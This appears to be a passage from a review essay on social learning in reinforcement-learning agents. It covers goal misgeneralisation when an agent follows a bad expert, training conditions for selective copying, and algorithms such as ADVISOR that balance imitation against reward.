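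The anti-expert was a useful source of information. Five spheres have ten possible pairs of neighbours, five right and five wrong, and the wrong pairs also form a ring. If an anti-expert made a full circuit of all five spheres, a learner that noticed the penalties could find the right order by connecting each sphere to the two that the anti-expert had not connected it to. The people in Schultner's colour experiments similarly learned to choose against a misleading majority.

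Shah and colleagues class the agent's failure as goal misgeneralisation because its behaviour fitted the goal of imitating the demonstration, not the intended goal of visiting the rewarding spheres. Their definition also requires that the agent still has the abilities needed for the intended goal. The definition is based on behaviour, so the agent doesn't have to represent a goal internally.

They contrast this with a simple loss of ability. When they turned the agent's view of the world upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map and did nothing coherent, so it did little harm. The agent that followed the anti-expert still moved skilfully around obstacles, which allowed it to collect so many penalties.

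The problem also differs from a badly designed reward, which can lead even a perfect learner to the wrong behavior. The rewards in this experiment were correct throughout, but two policies that behaved alike in training received the same rewards.

### Was following simply the best policy to learn?

One could object that the agent learned what its training rewarded. The bots it trained with always knew the order, so an agent that stopped following when penalties started would have earned about the same as one that always followed.

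Training may even have favoured ignoring the penalties. When the agent lost a point beside a perfect expert, the mistake must have been its own, such as lagging behind or brushing against the wrong sphere, so the best response was to return to the expert. This explanation would fit the activity of the unit described above, although nobody has tested the connection.

This objection explains how the failure arose, but it doesn't conflict with calling the failure goal misgeneralisation, which by definition involves a policy that does well in training. A stronger objection is that the main agent might have followed the anti-expert partly because it didn't know how to find the order without an expert. It couldn't solve the task alone in the researchers' test, and adaptive difficulty had kept it from learning to experiment.

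The answer depends partly on what counts as an ability. Shah and colleagues provisionally say that a model can do a task if a little further training would teach it the task much faster than training from scratch would. The agent in the small world went from following to experimenting, while agents without an expert learned nothing useful. The main agent might therefore have learned to experiment fairly quickly too, but the researchers didn't test this.

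A missing skill can't explain the whole failure. An agent that couldn't find the right order could still have avoided further penalties by not entering any more spheres. The episode in which the expert went wrong halfway through is the best evidence that the agent had a workable alternative and didn't use it, because by then the agent already had a good route and could remember such routes.

A useful further test would pair an anti-expert with the independent agent from the fourth phase, which knew how to find the order without help. If that agent still followed the anti-expert, the habit of following would be to blame. If it left, much of the main agent's problem might come from having been kept dependent.

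### Would training with worse experts help?

Bhoopchand and colleagues attribute the failure to training with near-perfect experts. They propose, but didn't test, training with a variety of experts, including noisy ones and ones with different goals, so that the agent learns whom to copy and when to explore for itself.

Bhoopchand and colleagues did vary the bot's speed during training, and the average time before it vanished or reappeared ranged from 45 to 900 steps. Their supplement describes these changes as making the expert less reliable, but the bot still had the right order. The supplement also mentions extra experiments on how the expert's reliability affects learning, but its results include none that varied how often the expert was right.

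Some rough arithmetic suggests why the proposal could work. Suppose an episode allows 20 sphere visits and one expert in 20 is an anti-expert. An agent that always follows earns 20 points with a good expert and −18 with an anti-expert. An agent that follows good experts but leaves an anti-expert at the first penalty, then works out the order efficiently, could earn about 16 with the anti-expert. This second agent would earn about 1.7 points more per episode on average. Reinforcement learning could then favor it, whereas both agents earn the same when every expert is good.

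Too many bad experts could stop the agent from learning to follow. Once just over half are bad, an agent that always follows does worse than one that avoids the spheres. Agents without an expert bot already learned to avoid the spheres, and a learner would have to overcome that tendency before it could discover that some experts are worth following. It might help to start with good experts and introduce bad ones gradually.

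The adaptive difficulty would need to change as well. It relies on the cultural transmission score, which would reward an agent for copying an anti-expert. It also makes the tasks harder while the agent depends on the expert, even though an agent gains from leaving a bad guide only if it has some ability to explore. A better measure would compare the agent's score with the higher of the scores it could have earned by following or by acting alone.

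More varied training has fixed goal misgeneralisation in simpler cases. Shah and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game where the coin is normally at the far right of the level. The agent learned to run to the end and usually ignored a coin placed in the middle. When the coin could be anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training, the agent learned to collect it wherever it was.

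A little variety was enough there, but the agent could see the coin. A bad expert may look just like a good one until the penalties arrive, so the sphere agent would have to learn to use its recent rewards to tell which kind it is following. Shah and colleagues also point out that developers can't easily foresee every kind of variety an agent will need. An agent trained with anti-experts from the first step might still trust one that behaved well for 900 steps before going wrong.

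Nobody seems to have published a direct test, in which the GoalCycle3D agent trains with a mixture of good and bad experts and then meets a new bad one. The closest later work is *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (2024), which trains agents to learn from one another over successive generations. During training, each agent watches an expert whose behaviour includes an adjustable amount of random noise. This noise is meant to teach the agent that others may be doing less than their best, so that it copies selectively. The agent must also be able to act alone by its last trial and explore enough to improve on the previous generation.

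This method encourages the independence that GoalCycle3D's adaptive difficulty limited. But noise is only half of the proposal. An agent could learn to improve on an expert that makes random mistakes and still follow one that consistently pursues the wrong goal.

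## Which training conditions make reinforcement learners follow selectively?

Besides adding bad experts, researchers have varied other conditions that can change what an agent learns about following: the penalty for exploring alone, how much the agent can see of a demonstrator's success, how often it has to act without a demonstrator, and how often the task changes. Ndousse and colleagues tried several of these in the grid game that GoalCycle3D extends, but they first had to get their agents to pay attention to experts at all.

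### Why reward alone teaches little about an expert

Suppose an agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal, and only reaching the goal earns a reward. Early in training, the agent sees an expert open the door, which it would rarely do itself by acting randomly. If the agent then fails to reach the goal, the reward that follows each step, $R_t$, is zero. The basic reinforcement-learning update multiplies each step's contribution by $R_t$, so the whole update is zero and the agent learns nothing from the expert. Methods that estimate the value of each action have the same problem. After many episodes without reward, all the estimates approach zero, and a network can output zero everywhere without keeping track of the door or the expert.

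Ndousse and colleagues gave the network a second job, which was to predict its next observation from the current one and its own action. Training reduces the average error

$$J=\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \left|s_{t+1}-\hat{s}_{t+1}\right|$$

where $s_{t+1}$ is what the agent sees next and $\hat{s}_{t+1}$ is what it predicted. An expert opening a door causes a large error the first few times, so the network has to learn how doors and experts behave even while it earns nothing. This doesn't push the agent to copy. It improves the network's picture of the scene, and reward still determines what the agent does. The agent must therefore also earn reward in situations where the expert's behaviour stands out, as *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* points out.

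Agents needed both to train beside experts and to learn to predict the next observation. Those with only one of these conditions never solved the task. Most agents with both eventually outscored the experts, although some runs failed completely. Reconstructing the current observation instead of predicting the next one also helped, but less, probably because an agent can reconstruct a scene without knowing what the expert will do next.

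### Making exploration expensive

The main version of the game has three identical tiles on a small grid. The scoring is the same as in GoalCycle3D, except that only one direction is correct and a wrong tile loses the agent 1.5 points. A beginner that picks at random between the other two tiles loses 0.25 points per visit on average, so it does better to collect the first point and stop. All the agents that trained alone settled on this strategy.

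Without the penalty, the same random choice gains half a point per visit, and the agent can learn the task by trial and error. Ndousse and colleagues trained agents beside experts under this rule and found that the agents didn't come to rely on the experts. When the researchers added a fourth tile, these agents scored about as well as the original three-tile experts, which suggests that they had learned a similar solution on their own.

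The experts had to work out the order of the tiles in each episode. With the penalty in place, the successful learners waited while an expert tried the tiles and took the penalties, and followed it only once it had found the order. This is how they outscored the experts, and it is good evidence that they followed only when following helped them. But every expert they trained with was heading towards a good solution, so they needed to learn when to start following an expert, and never when to stop.

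A large penalty for mistakes can also make it harder for a learner to leave a bad guide, because it then has to risk mistakes of its own. In the three-tile game this risk is small, since a single wrong tile reveals the whole order and two right ones more than make up for the loss. The agents that trained alone never discovered this, but the experts did because they started with a low penalty that the researchers gradually raised. A learner might need a similar period of low penalties before it can manage without a guide.

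### When the demonstrator knows more

Exploring also takes longer when a learner can't see its goal. In *Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, Borsa, Munos and colleagues (2017) put a learner and a teacher in a two-room grid with a goal in one of eight corners, and the teacher always knew which one. The learner earned reward only for reaching the goal, not for staying near the teacher.

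If the learner could see the whole grid and the goal, the teacher made no difference to its final performance. If it could not see the goal, it learned to use the teacher. A learner that checks the corners one by one has to visit 4.5 of them on average, so it gains a lot by following a teacher that goes straight to the right one. The teacher also helped learners that could see only their immediate surroundings, even when they could recognise the goal once it came into view.

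This dependence on the teacher was sensible. The learner learned that staying close to this moving object led to reward, which didn't require representing the teacher as an agent with goals. The habit worked without further training in a new layout with nine rooms. But when the researchers removed the teacher, the learner mostly waited in its starting room for the teacher to appear.

Borsa and colleagues give a mathematical reason why adding a teacher shouldn't hurt. A learner can always ignore the teacher, so the best policy when the teacher is visible gets at least as much reward as the best policy without a teacher. The argument assumes that the teacher's policy stays the same. If it changes, the learner faces a different problem, and what it learned before the change may work worse than ignoring the teacher.

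A preliminary study also used a teacher whose goal lay in the opposite direction from the learner's. Like a misleading majority, such a teacher is still informative, so a learner could learn to use it through ordinary training. Noticing that a good teacher has gone bad is a different skill, because the learner has to change how it treats the same teacher.

### Showing how well others are doing

Ndousse and colleagues made success visible by changing each agent's colour from red towards blue as it earned rewards. The colour depends on a score $c_t$:

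$$c_t=\begin{cases}0.99\,c_{t-1}+r_t & \text{if } r_t\ge 0\\ 0 & \text{if } r_t<0\end{cases}$$

where $r_t$ is the agent's latest reward. If an agent stops earning, its score halves in about 69 steps, and a single penalty wipes it out. An expert with a long perfect record therefore looks no better after one mistake than an agent that has earned nothing. A learner that paid attention to colour would get an immediate warning when a demonstrator went wrong, which a lifetime average would not give.

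However, the colour shows what the demonstrator earns, so a demonstrator with a different goal could stay blue while leading the learner into penalties. In these experiments, all agents earned rewards by the same rules. Ndousse and colleagues left demonstrators with different goals to future work, along with the problem of judging demonstrators without such a cue.

In *Social learning spontaneously emerges by searching optimal heuristics with deep reinforcement learning*, Ha and Jeong (2023) simulated 100 agents that each held a string of 15 zeros and ones, whose payoff depended on how the digits combined. At every step, each agent saw the strings and exact payoffs of three others and produced a new string. All the agents shared one policy, which reinforcement learning adjusted to increase each agent's own payoff.

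The policy began by producing random strings, then learned to copy the most common string it saw, and then switched to copying the one with the highest payoff. Finally, it learned to copy the best string only if that string had a higher payoff than its own, and otherwise to search at random. The finished policy's average payoff was 83.0 out of a possible 100. The best of 12 hand-written rules, which worked in much the same way, averaged 77.5.

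The last stage includes a rule for when not to copy, and nobody programmed the policy to follow it. But the conditions were very favourable. The agents saw true payoffs, and the simulation kept a new string only if it had a higher payoff than the old one, so the agents didn't have to notice for themselves that a copied behaviour had failed, as a critical social learner does.

The policy also learned to copy later in training when Ha and Jeong removed information about how common each string was, and it took much longer to reach its final form when it had to rank the payoffs itself. When they rewarded every agent with the group's average payoff, the policy didn't learn to copy at all. An agent's own choice barely affects an average over 100 agents, so the reward carried little information about whether copying had helped.

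### Training with good and bad company

Ndousse and colleagues also trained learners beside imperfect experts. These learners still did better than agents that trained alone, but only one run in five surpassed its experts, compared with most runs when the experts were near-optimal. In a separate maze test, two agents that moved at random accompanied the experts, and the learners still outperformed the other methods. However, none of the imperfect experts or random agents consistently headed for the wrong place.

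In *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, noise corrupts the private information that the demonstrator acts on, so it can head purposefully towards the wrong target instead of moving unsteadily. Training with demonstrators that were too reliable or too unreliable made agents worse at building on what earlier generations had learned. An agent has little reason to explore if its demonstrator is nearly perfect, and little reason to watch a demonstrator that performs very poorly.

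Agents can learn which others are worth following if success is easy to see. In *Social-spatial dependencies for learning visual navigation* (Govoni and Romanczuk, 2026), simulated agents had to find a hidden patch in a square room they shared with up to five others. Some of the others walked straight to the patch and the rest wandered at random. A learner could see where the others were and whether they had reached the patch. The researchers trained the learners' networks with an evolutionary method, which tries many variations of a network and favours those that perform best.

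Learners reliably came to depend on others only if at least two of their companions were skilled, regardless of the number of wanderers. Some learners that trained with both skilled agents and wanderers became followers that waited at the start and moved only towards agents already on the patch. Training with wanderers had taught them to check for success before following, so they waited longer than followers trained without wanderers, which could make them slower overall.

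This is the best support so far for the proposal to train GoalCycle3D agents with varied experts, but the result depended on details of the simulation. When agents could pass through one another instead of colliding, far fewer learners in mixed groups became followers. Even in the original simulation, about a third of the learners relied on landmarks instead of other agents. The followers could also judge other agents easily, because an agent on the patch has already succeeded. In GoalCycle3D, a guide partway through a sequence of spheres has succeeded only up to that point, so the learner has to keep checking.

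### Practice without a demonstrator

A learner that always has an expert nearby can lose skills it once had. Ndousse and colleagues followed one of their agents through training. At first it could solve the three-tile game alone, but after about 500,000 episodes it had come to rely on experts. It did better with them than before, but no longer explored when alone.

Ndousse and colleagues then continued training the agent from that point, but left it alone in 75 per cent of episodes. It regained its independent skill and could still use experts when they were there. It also did better alone than agents that had never trained with experts, because those agents had never found the solution. This result comes from a single agent, and the researchers didn't compare different proportions of solo practice.

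Borsa and colleagues ended their learner's dependence on the teacher in a similar way. They hid the teacher a quarter of the time, then half, then three-quarters, and finally always, and the learner became able to find the goal by itself. *Artificial Generational Intelligence* also phases out the demonstrator, but within each episode, steadily lowering the chance of seeing it from 100 per cent in the first trial to zero in the last.

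Solo practice gives an agent a way to act without an expert, but it doesn't necessarily teach the agent to stop following a bad one. An agent could learn to follow whenever it sees an expert and to act alone whenever it doesn't. It would pass all these tests and still follow a failing expert as long as the expert stayed in view. Ruling this out would require a test in which the expert stays in view but fails.

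The effect of a demonstrator leaving also depends on how the learner used it. In *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026) compared two of the accounts that Najar and colleagues had tested on people. Their simulated learners searched a 10-by-10 grid for rewards of different sizes, with an expert present for the first ten episodes and absent for the next ten. Here, decision biasing means the learner sometimes moves towards the expert instead of following its own choice, and value shaping means it adds a bonus to its value estimate for any action it sees the expert take.

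The researchers tried each method with two kinds of learner. A model-free learner learns only from the rewards and penalties it receives, while a model-based learner also builds a map of where its actions take it and uses it to rehearse. When the expert left, the model-free learner with decision biasing did worse than one that had never had an expert, because it had spent its time on the expert's routes and had learned little about the rest of the grid. The model-based learner with decision biasing recovered and eventually did best. Both learners with value shaping kept performing well.

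The collapse may be partly due to how Keßler and colleagues set up the learners. They tuned the social learners' settings, such as how often to move towards the expert, only for the ten episodes with the expert, which favours heavy reliance on it. They also had to fix how fast these learners learned from experience, because tuning kept producing low values that suppressed individual learning. The same thing could happen with other methods if a developer judges agents only by how well they do beside a good expert.

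### Changing the task

An agent has no use for demonstrators if it can memorise the answer. When Ha and Jeong trained their policy on a single set of payoffs, it learned to produce the best string regardless of what its neighbours did. With ten sets, it learned a strategy that did well on all ten but still ignored its neighbours and failed on any new set. Copying emerged only when every round of training used new payoffs.

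Training this way can prepare an agent for tasks it has never seen. When Ndousse and colleagues added the fourth tile, the number of possible orders rose from two to six. The three-tile experts kept entering tiles in the wrong order and received large negative scores, and agents trained by imitation did even worse. The agents that had learned to use experts did better than both because they could take cues from new experts at the four-tile game.

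These changes all happened between episodes. Ha and Jeong also trained a policy while replacing the payoffs every 50 steps, which suddenly made everyone's string outdated. This policy copied more faithfully than the others, reproducing the digits of a better string with 99.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 92.7 per cent for a policy that had 400 steps in a simpler, unchanging world. If accuracy were the same for all 15 digits, the first policy would copy a whole string exactly about 91 per cent of the time and the second about 32 per cent.

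This result is compatible with Rogers' model, in which faster change reduces copying, because the agents had different information. Rogers' copiers can't tell whether a behaviour is out of date, but these agents saw everyone's new payoffs as soon as the world changed, so they never had to rely on an old reputation. With only 50 steps before the next change, they also had good reason to adopt a better string quickly.

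In one experiment, Keßler and colleagues tested the effect of outdated lessons by swapping two of the rewards when the expert left. Performance dropped for almost all the learners. Value shaping had a particular weakness because the expert's bonuses could now point to the wrong places, and a learner can correct such a bonus only by trying the action again. If each try closes a fifth of the gap between the learner's estimate and the actual result, about half the error remains after three tries. The model-based learners all recovered within the ten episodes. The expert had already gone, though, so none of the learners had to decide whether to stop following it.

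### Copying when uncertain

Agents can also learn to copy selectively when they have good information about how reliable their own judgement is. In *Learning Together, Better, Faster* (Barfuss, Tittel and Mann, 2026), two agents each guess which of two states the world is in. A coin flip decides which agent goes first in each round. Each receives a strong or weak signal pointing to one state, and the second also sees the first agent's guess. A right guess earns a point and a wrong one loses a point.

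When the two states are equally likely, the second agent learns to trust its own strong signals but to follow the first agent when its own signal is weak. This helps because, at a moderate noise level in Barfuss and colleagues' model, the first agent's choice is right 69 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for a weak signal and 82 per cent for a strong one. Copying only on a weak signal makes the second agent right 74 per cent of the time and raises the pair's average reward by about 13 per cent. The largest gain they found was 14 per cent.

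In this example, the second agent should stop deferring if the first agent's accuracy falls below 61 per cent. The researchers didn't test a first agent that got worse, but their results suggest that learning to stop could take a long time. Learning slowed greatly wherever two strategies earned nearly the same amount, and a first agent that gradually got worse would pass through such a point. The delay would do little harm at first, because deferring would earn almost as much as not deferring.

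Agents with a perfect model of the environment learned about twice as fast in pairs as alone, assuming that waiting to watch another agent takes no time. Agents without a model learned about half as fast in pairs as alone, though they eventually gained as much reward from company as agents with a model did.

*Meta-control of social learning strategies* (2021) describes a method that uses uncertainty about which actions bring reward to choose between individual learning and two kinds of social learning. However, uncertainty could mislead a learner that has only one demonstrator. If copied actions stop working, the learner becomes less sure what to do, and a simple rule of copying when uncertain would make it copy the failing demonstrator again.

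### A learner that judges strangers

*Exploiting Expertise of Non-Expert and Diverse Agents in Social Bandit Learning* (Mirzaei, Shariatpanahi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that lets a learner stop copying a demonstrator that is getting worse, even if the learner can't see what the demonstrator earns. The method is designed for bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs. The learner sees which options the other agents choose but has no information about their skill or goals.

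From its own rewards, the learner works out the chance $\pi_{\text{own}}(a)$ that each option $a$ is the best. It also keeps a running estimate $\hat{\pi}_i(a)$ of how often agent $i$ chooses each option, with more weight on recent choices. It then gives every agent, including itself, a score:

$$Z_i=\sum_a \pi_{\text{own}}(a)\,\hat{\pi}_i(a)^{1/c}$$

where $c$ is a constant between zero and one. The score is high if an agent consistently chooses options that the learner's own experience favours. The learner follows whichever agent scores highest, or acts alone if that is itself.

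Suppose the learner thinks three options have a 70, 20 and 10 per cent chance of being the best, and $c$ is 0.5. A demonstrator that picks the first option 90 per cent of the time, and each of the others 5 per cent, scores 0.57. One that prefers the third option just as strongly scores 0.08. The learner would score 0.35 by using its own beliefs as its policy, so it follows the first demonstrator and ignores the second. If the first demonstrator then starts switching to the third option, the learner will stop following it once it estimates that the demonstrator picks the first option less than about 70 per cent of the time.

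Like the people in Najar's experiments, this learner judges demonstrators by whether they agree with it. But only its own rewards change its beliefs about the options, so a bad demonstrator can't give it a false belief and then gain trust by agreeing with that belief. The learner also keeps a small chance of trying every option. Mirzaei and colleagues proved that it eventually finds the best one if the payoffs don't change.

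In simulations with ten options, the learner soon ignored demonstrators that chose at random or always picked the worst option, and went back to learning alone. Another method that relies more on others did better with a perfect demonstrator but much worse when no demonstrator was useful. The more cautious learner benefits less from a good demonstrator because it needs its own experience before it can recognise one.

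The researchers also tested a demonstrator that began by always choosing the best option and got slightly worse on every trial. By trial 1,000 it was choosing at random, which meant picking the best option 10 per cent of the time. Another demonstrator improved at the same rate, and halfway through, each picked the best option 55 per cent of the time. The learner changed whom it followed as the demonstrators' quality changed.

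This is the most direct test among these studies, but its problem was easier than the one the GoalCycle3D agent faced. The demonstrator declined slowly into random behaviour instead of suddenly pursuing a wrong goal, a better demonstrator was available, and the learner had hundreds of trials to learn the payoffs for itself. The algorithm also included the rule for leaving a demonstrator, whereas a neural network that learns from reward would have to discover a similar rule. These experiments don't show which training conditions would lead it to do so.

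| Training condition | Agent | What the experiment showed | Did a demonstrator turn bad midway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of exploring | Grid agents of Ndousse and colleagues | Agents relied on experts when mistakes lost 1.5 points, but not when mistakes were free | No |
| Cost of exploring | Grid agents of Borsa and colleagues | Agents used a teacher when they lacked information about the goal | No |
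| Cost of exploring | Paired learners of Barfuss and colleagues | Agents learned to copy when their own signals were weak | No |
| Variety of demonstrators | Grid agents of Ndousse and colleagues | Imperfect experts still helped, but only one run in five surpassed them | No |
| Variety of demonstrators | Agents in *Artificial Generational Intelligence* | Demonstrators that were too reliable or too unreliable both hindered progress over generations | No |
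| Variety of demonstrators | Bandit learner of Mirzaei and colleagues | The learner ignored useless companions and followed useful ones | Yes, gradually, while another improved |
| Visible success | Navigating agents of Govoni and Romanczuk | Followers trained among wanderers waited for agents that had reached the patch | No |
| Visible success | String-copying agents of Ha and Jeong | Agents learned to copy only those that earned more than they did | Only through the payoff changes listed below |
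| Solo practice | Grid agents of Ndousse and colleagues and Borsa and colleagues | Time without experts restored independent skill | No, the experts were absent |
| Solo practice | Simulated learners of Keßler and colleagues | Without such practice, one type of learner collapsed when the expert left | No |
| Changing tasks | String-copying agents of Ha and Jeong | Agents learned to copy when payoffs kept changing between rounds, but not with one or ten fixed sets | In one version, all strings went out of date every 50 steps, but the new payoffs were visible |
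| Changing tasks | Simulated learners of Keßler and colleagues | Model-based learners recovered after two rewards swapped places | No, the expert left at the same moment |

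## How can a training algorithm decide when to drop its teacher?

Agents that train beside a live demonstrator have to learn for themselves when to follow it. A developer can instead build that decision into the training algorithm, which sets how much the agent learns from imitation and how much from reward. Researchers usually call the demonstrator in this setting a teacher. It is often a program or another trained network that, unlike a recording, can show what it would do in any situation the learner reaches.

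### Switching on a fixed schedule

The simplest method starts with imitation and moves to reinforcement learning on a timetable. At training step $n$, the algorithm minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_n=\beta_n L_{\text{imitation}}+(1-\beta_n)L_{\text{reward}}$$

where $\beta_n$ starts at one and later falls to zero. The fall can be gradual or sudden, as in *Fast Policy Learning through Imitation and Reinforcement* (2018). This order makes sense because a beginner rarely earns rewards by chance, while a more skilled learner may be held back only by the limits of its teacher.

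But $\beta_n$ depends only on time, so a schedule treats every situation alike. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, by Luca Weihs, Unnat Jain and colleagues, gives an example in which this fails badly. An agent faces four doors. One opens with a long code that never changes and hides a reward of 1. Of the other three, one hides a reward of 2 and two hide a penalty of 2, and these are rearranged every episode. The teacher knows which door hides the reward of 2 and goes straight to it.

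The learner can't see what the teacher knows, so it learns to open one of those three doors at random and loses two-thirds of a point on average. It would do better to enter the code. Once the schedule moves to reinforcement learning, the learner has to unlearn that habit and then find the code by luck. A code of ten digits with three possible values each would have 59,049 possibilities. If the teacher could also enter the code, the learner should copy it at the keypad but not when choosing a door, and a single value of $\beta_n$ can't treat the two steps differently.

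### The imitation gap

The random choice of door is what perfect imitation produces when the learner has less information than the teacher. Weihs and colleagues prove that the best imitator plays the average of the teacher's actions over all the situations that look the same to the learner:

$$\pi_{\text{imitator}}(o)=\mathbb{E}\big[\pi_{\text{teacher}}(s)\mid s \text{ looks like } o\big]$$

They define the imitation gap as the difference between this averaged policy and the teacher's own.

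The second example is an agent in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end. Suppose each end is ten steps away and the agent can see only one step ahead. The teacher knows where the goal is and walks straight there. Because the teacher goes left half the time and right half the time, the imitator wanders at random until it sees an end. That takes 81 steps on average, and reaching the goal takes about 91. An agent that picked a direction and turned back if it found nothing would need 19 on average. The teacher makes no mistakes here, and more demonstrations wouldn't help.

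### How ADVISOR weights each situation

Weihs and colleagues propose ADVISOR, which balances imitation against reward separately in each situation. To estimate where the imitation gap is large, it trains an auxiliary policy alongside the learner, usually sharing most of the learner's network. This policy is trained only to predict the teacher's action from what the learner can see. If it predicts well, the learner has the information it needs to copy the teacher. If it still predicts badly after long training, the teacher is probably using information that the learner lacks.

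The agent's own policy would be a less reliable guide because it also learns from reward, so a mismatch with the teacher could mean either that the agent can't copy the teacher or that it has found something better.

ADVISOR measures the mismatch in situation $s$ with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It turns this number, $D(s)$, into a weight:

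$$w(s)=e^{-\alpha D(s)}$$

A larger $\alpha$ makes the weight fall faster as the mismatch grows. If the teacher always takes one action in $s$, and the auxiliary policy gives that action probability $p$, the weight is simply $p^{\alpha}$. The agent then minimises the average of

$$w(s)\,L_{\text{imitation}}(s)+\big(1-w(s)\big)\,L_{\text{reward}}(s)$$

With $\alpha=4$, the four-door game might look like this, assuming that the teacher also shows how to enter the code:

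| Situation | Chance the auxiliary policy gives the teacher's action | Weight on imitation | Weight on reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a door | 33% | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Entering a digit of the code | 98% | 0.92 | 0.08 |

The agent learns from reward to avoid the three risky doors, and it learns the code from imitation. A new auxiliary policy predicts badly everywhere, so imitation starts with little weight. Some versions of ADVISOR avoid this by beginning with pure imitation.

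In the door experiment, ADVISOR earned an average reward of 1, the most an agent can expect without the teacher's knowledge. Reinforcement learning alone earned 0, imitation alone −0.59, and standard combinations of the two −0.17. In a hard version of a game about crossing rivers of lava, ADVISOR scored 0.80 out of 1, while every other method scored 0.

ADVISOR's advantage was smaller in tasks that the researchers had not designed to have a large imitation gap. On the ordinary lava game, it scored 0.96 and the standard combinations scored 0.94. In realistic simulated homes, it reached a given point in 88 per cent of trials, compared with 79 per cent for the best alternative. In the task of finding an object, it learned faster than reinforcement learning alone but finished slightly behind, with 30 per cent compared with 32 per cent.

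### A predictable teacher can still be wrong

ADVISOR also worked when the teacher gave random advice whenever the agent got close to the goal. In the lava game, it scored 0.94, while standard combinations scored 0.74 and pure imitation 0.02. The auxiliary policy can't predict random advice, so the weight on imitation falls.

This success depends on the advice being erratic, because the weight measures whether the learner can imitate the teacher, not whether the teacher earns more. Suppose one button pays a point, another pays nothing, and the teacher always presses the one that pays nothing. The auxiliary policy soon predicts this with 99 per cent confidence, which gives imitation a weight of 0.96. As its confidence grows, the rewards count for less. The anti-expert that misled DeepMind's agent would probably pass ADVISOR's test, since its wrong route is as predictable as the right one.

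The weight can also lead ADVISOR to discard good advice. If a teacher switches between two equally good routes for reasons the learner can't see, the auxiliary policy gives each route a 50 per cent chance. The weight on imitation drops to 0.06, although copying either route would work.

### Letting the teacher finish the job

To decide whether a teacher earns too little reward to keep, an algorithm has to compare rewards. *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher* (Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to do this for tasks in which a program builds an answer through a series of choices, such as working out the grammatical structure of a sentence.

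The learner makes its own choices up to some point. The algorithm then tries every option available there and has either the teacher or the learner, chosen at random, complete the answer. It scores the completed answers and trains the learner to prefer the options that led to fewer errors. The learner uses the teacher to find out how each option would turn out, and never copies the teacher's choices directly.

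Suppose option A leads to an error of 0.4 if the teacher completes the answer and 0.5 if the learner does, while option B leads to an error of 0.6 with the teacher and 0.1 with the learner. If the teacher always completed the answer, the learner would choose A. If each completes it half the time, A averages 0.45 and B averages 0.35, so the learner chooses B, which only the learner can use well.

Chang and colleagues prove that the learned policy $\bar{\pi}$ satisfies

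$$\beta\,\big[J(\bar{\pi})-J(\pi_{\text{teacher}})\big]+(1-\beta)\,G(\bar{\pi})\le T\delta$$

Here $J$ is a policy's expected error, $\beta$ is the chance that the teacher finishes an answer, and $T$ is the number of choices in that answer. $G$ is the total improvement available from changing the learner's choices one at a time, and $\delta$ measures how far training falls short of its target. However bad the teacher is, if $\delta$ is small, the learner is either about as good as its teacher, with little to gain from any single change, or clearly better.

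The guarantee is limited because $\delta$ may not shrink to zero even with unlimited data. In the worst case, the number of updates needed to reach a policy that no single change can improve grows as $2^T$, which is more than a billion for $T = 30$ choices. The method also needs a score for every finished answer and a way to return to the same point to try each option. Returning to the same point is easy when the agent is writing a sentence but hard when it is controlling a robot.

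The researchers tested it with three teachers on sentence structure. The figures are the percentage of words that the learner attached to the right place:

| Teacher | Teacher always finishes | Each finishes half the time | Learner always finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 90.7 | 90.5 | 86.9 |
| Good only when the choice is obvious | 87.1 | 90.2 | 86.8 |
| Chooses arbitrarily | 75.8 | 89.4 | 87.5 |

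Sharing the work lowered performance by 0.2 points with an optimal teacher and raised it by 13.6 points with an arbitrary one. The loss was larger, at 1.5 points, on a task of labelling parts of speech.

This algorithm limits the damage from a bad teacher but never drops the teacher, because $\beta$ stays at one half. *Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM* (2023) adapts the method to language models but returns to a schedule, replacing the random mixture with a switch to reinforcement learning at a set time.

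### Choosing the best guide in each state

Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal (2020), in *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles*, compare several teachers in each state, meaning each situation the learner can be in. They estimate the value $V^k(s)$, which is the total reward to expect if teacher $k$ takes over in state $s$ and continues to the end. The best available value is

$$f^{\max}(s)=\max_k V^k(s)$$

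and training pushes the learner towards the action $a$ that maximises its immediate reward $r$ plus the best available value in the next state $s'$:

$$a^*=\arg\max_a\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a)+f^{\max}(s')\big]$$

Suppose a robot has to cross a room and then open a door. One teacher crosses successfully 80 per cent of the time but opens the door only 20 per cent of the time, and the other's success rates are reversed. Either would complete the whole task 16 per cent of the time, so their overall records don't help the learner choose between them, but it can choose by looking one step ahead. Once the robot is across, the better door-opener succeeds 80 per cent of the time, so the learner should cross like the first teacher and open the door like the second, which raises its success rate to 64 per cent.

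If the values are exact, this policy earns at least as much from every state as the best single teacher would from there. With estimated values, Cheng and colleagues prove a weaker result. After $N$ rounds of training, the expected return of the best policy found is at least

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_k V^k(s_0)\Big]+\Delta-\varepsilon-O\!\left(\text{bias}+\sqrt{\text{variance}/N}\right)$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state, $\Delta$ is the gain from looking one step ahead, and $\varepsilon$ is the loss if the learner's network can't represent the ideal policy. The bias and variance come from errors in the estimates, and more training does not remove the bias.

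The algorithm must therefore observe rewards and have teachers that can take over partway through an episode, even from situations they would never have got into themselves. It has to see a bad teacher fail several times before it can lower that teacher's value. These failures are harmless in simulation but could be expensive on a real machine.

Cheng and colleagues used partly trained teachers in four simulated control tasks. Adding strictly weaker teachers to the best one often helped the learner improve, because a weak teacher can still be the best guide in some states. The benefit shrank in more complicated tasks, where the learner had to divide a limited number of trials among more teachers and so estimated each one's value less accurately.

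The comparison leaves out the learner itself. If it outgrows all its teachers in some state, it still measures its actions against the best of them. Liu, Yoneda and colleagues (2023), in *Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement*, add the learner to the list of candidates:

$$f^{+}(s)=\max\big\{V^1(s),\dots,V^K(s),V^{\text{learner}}(s)\big\}$$

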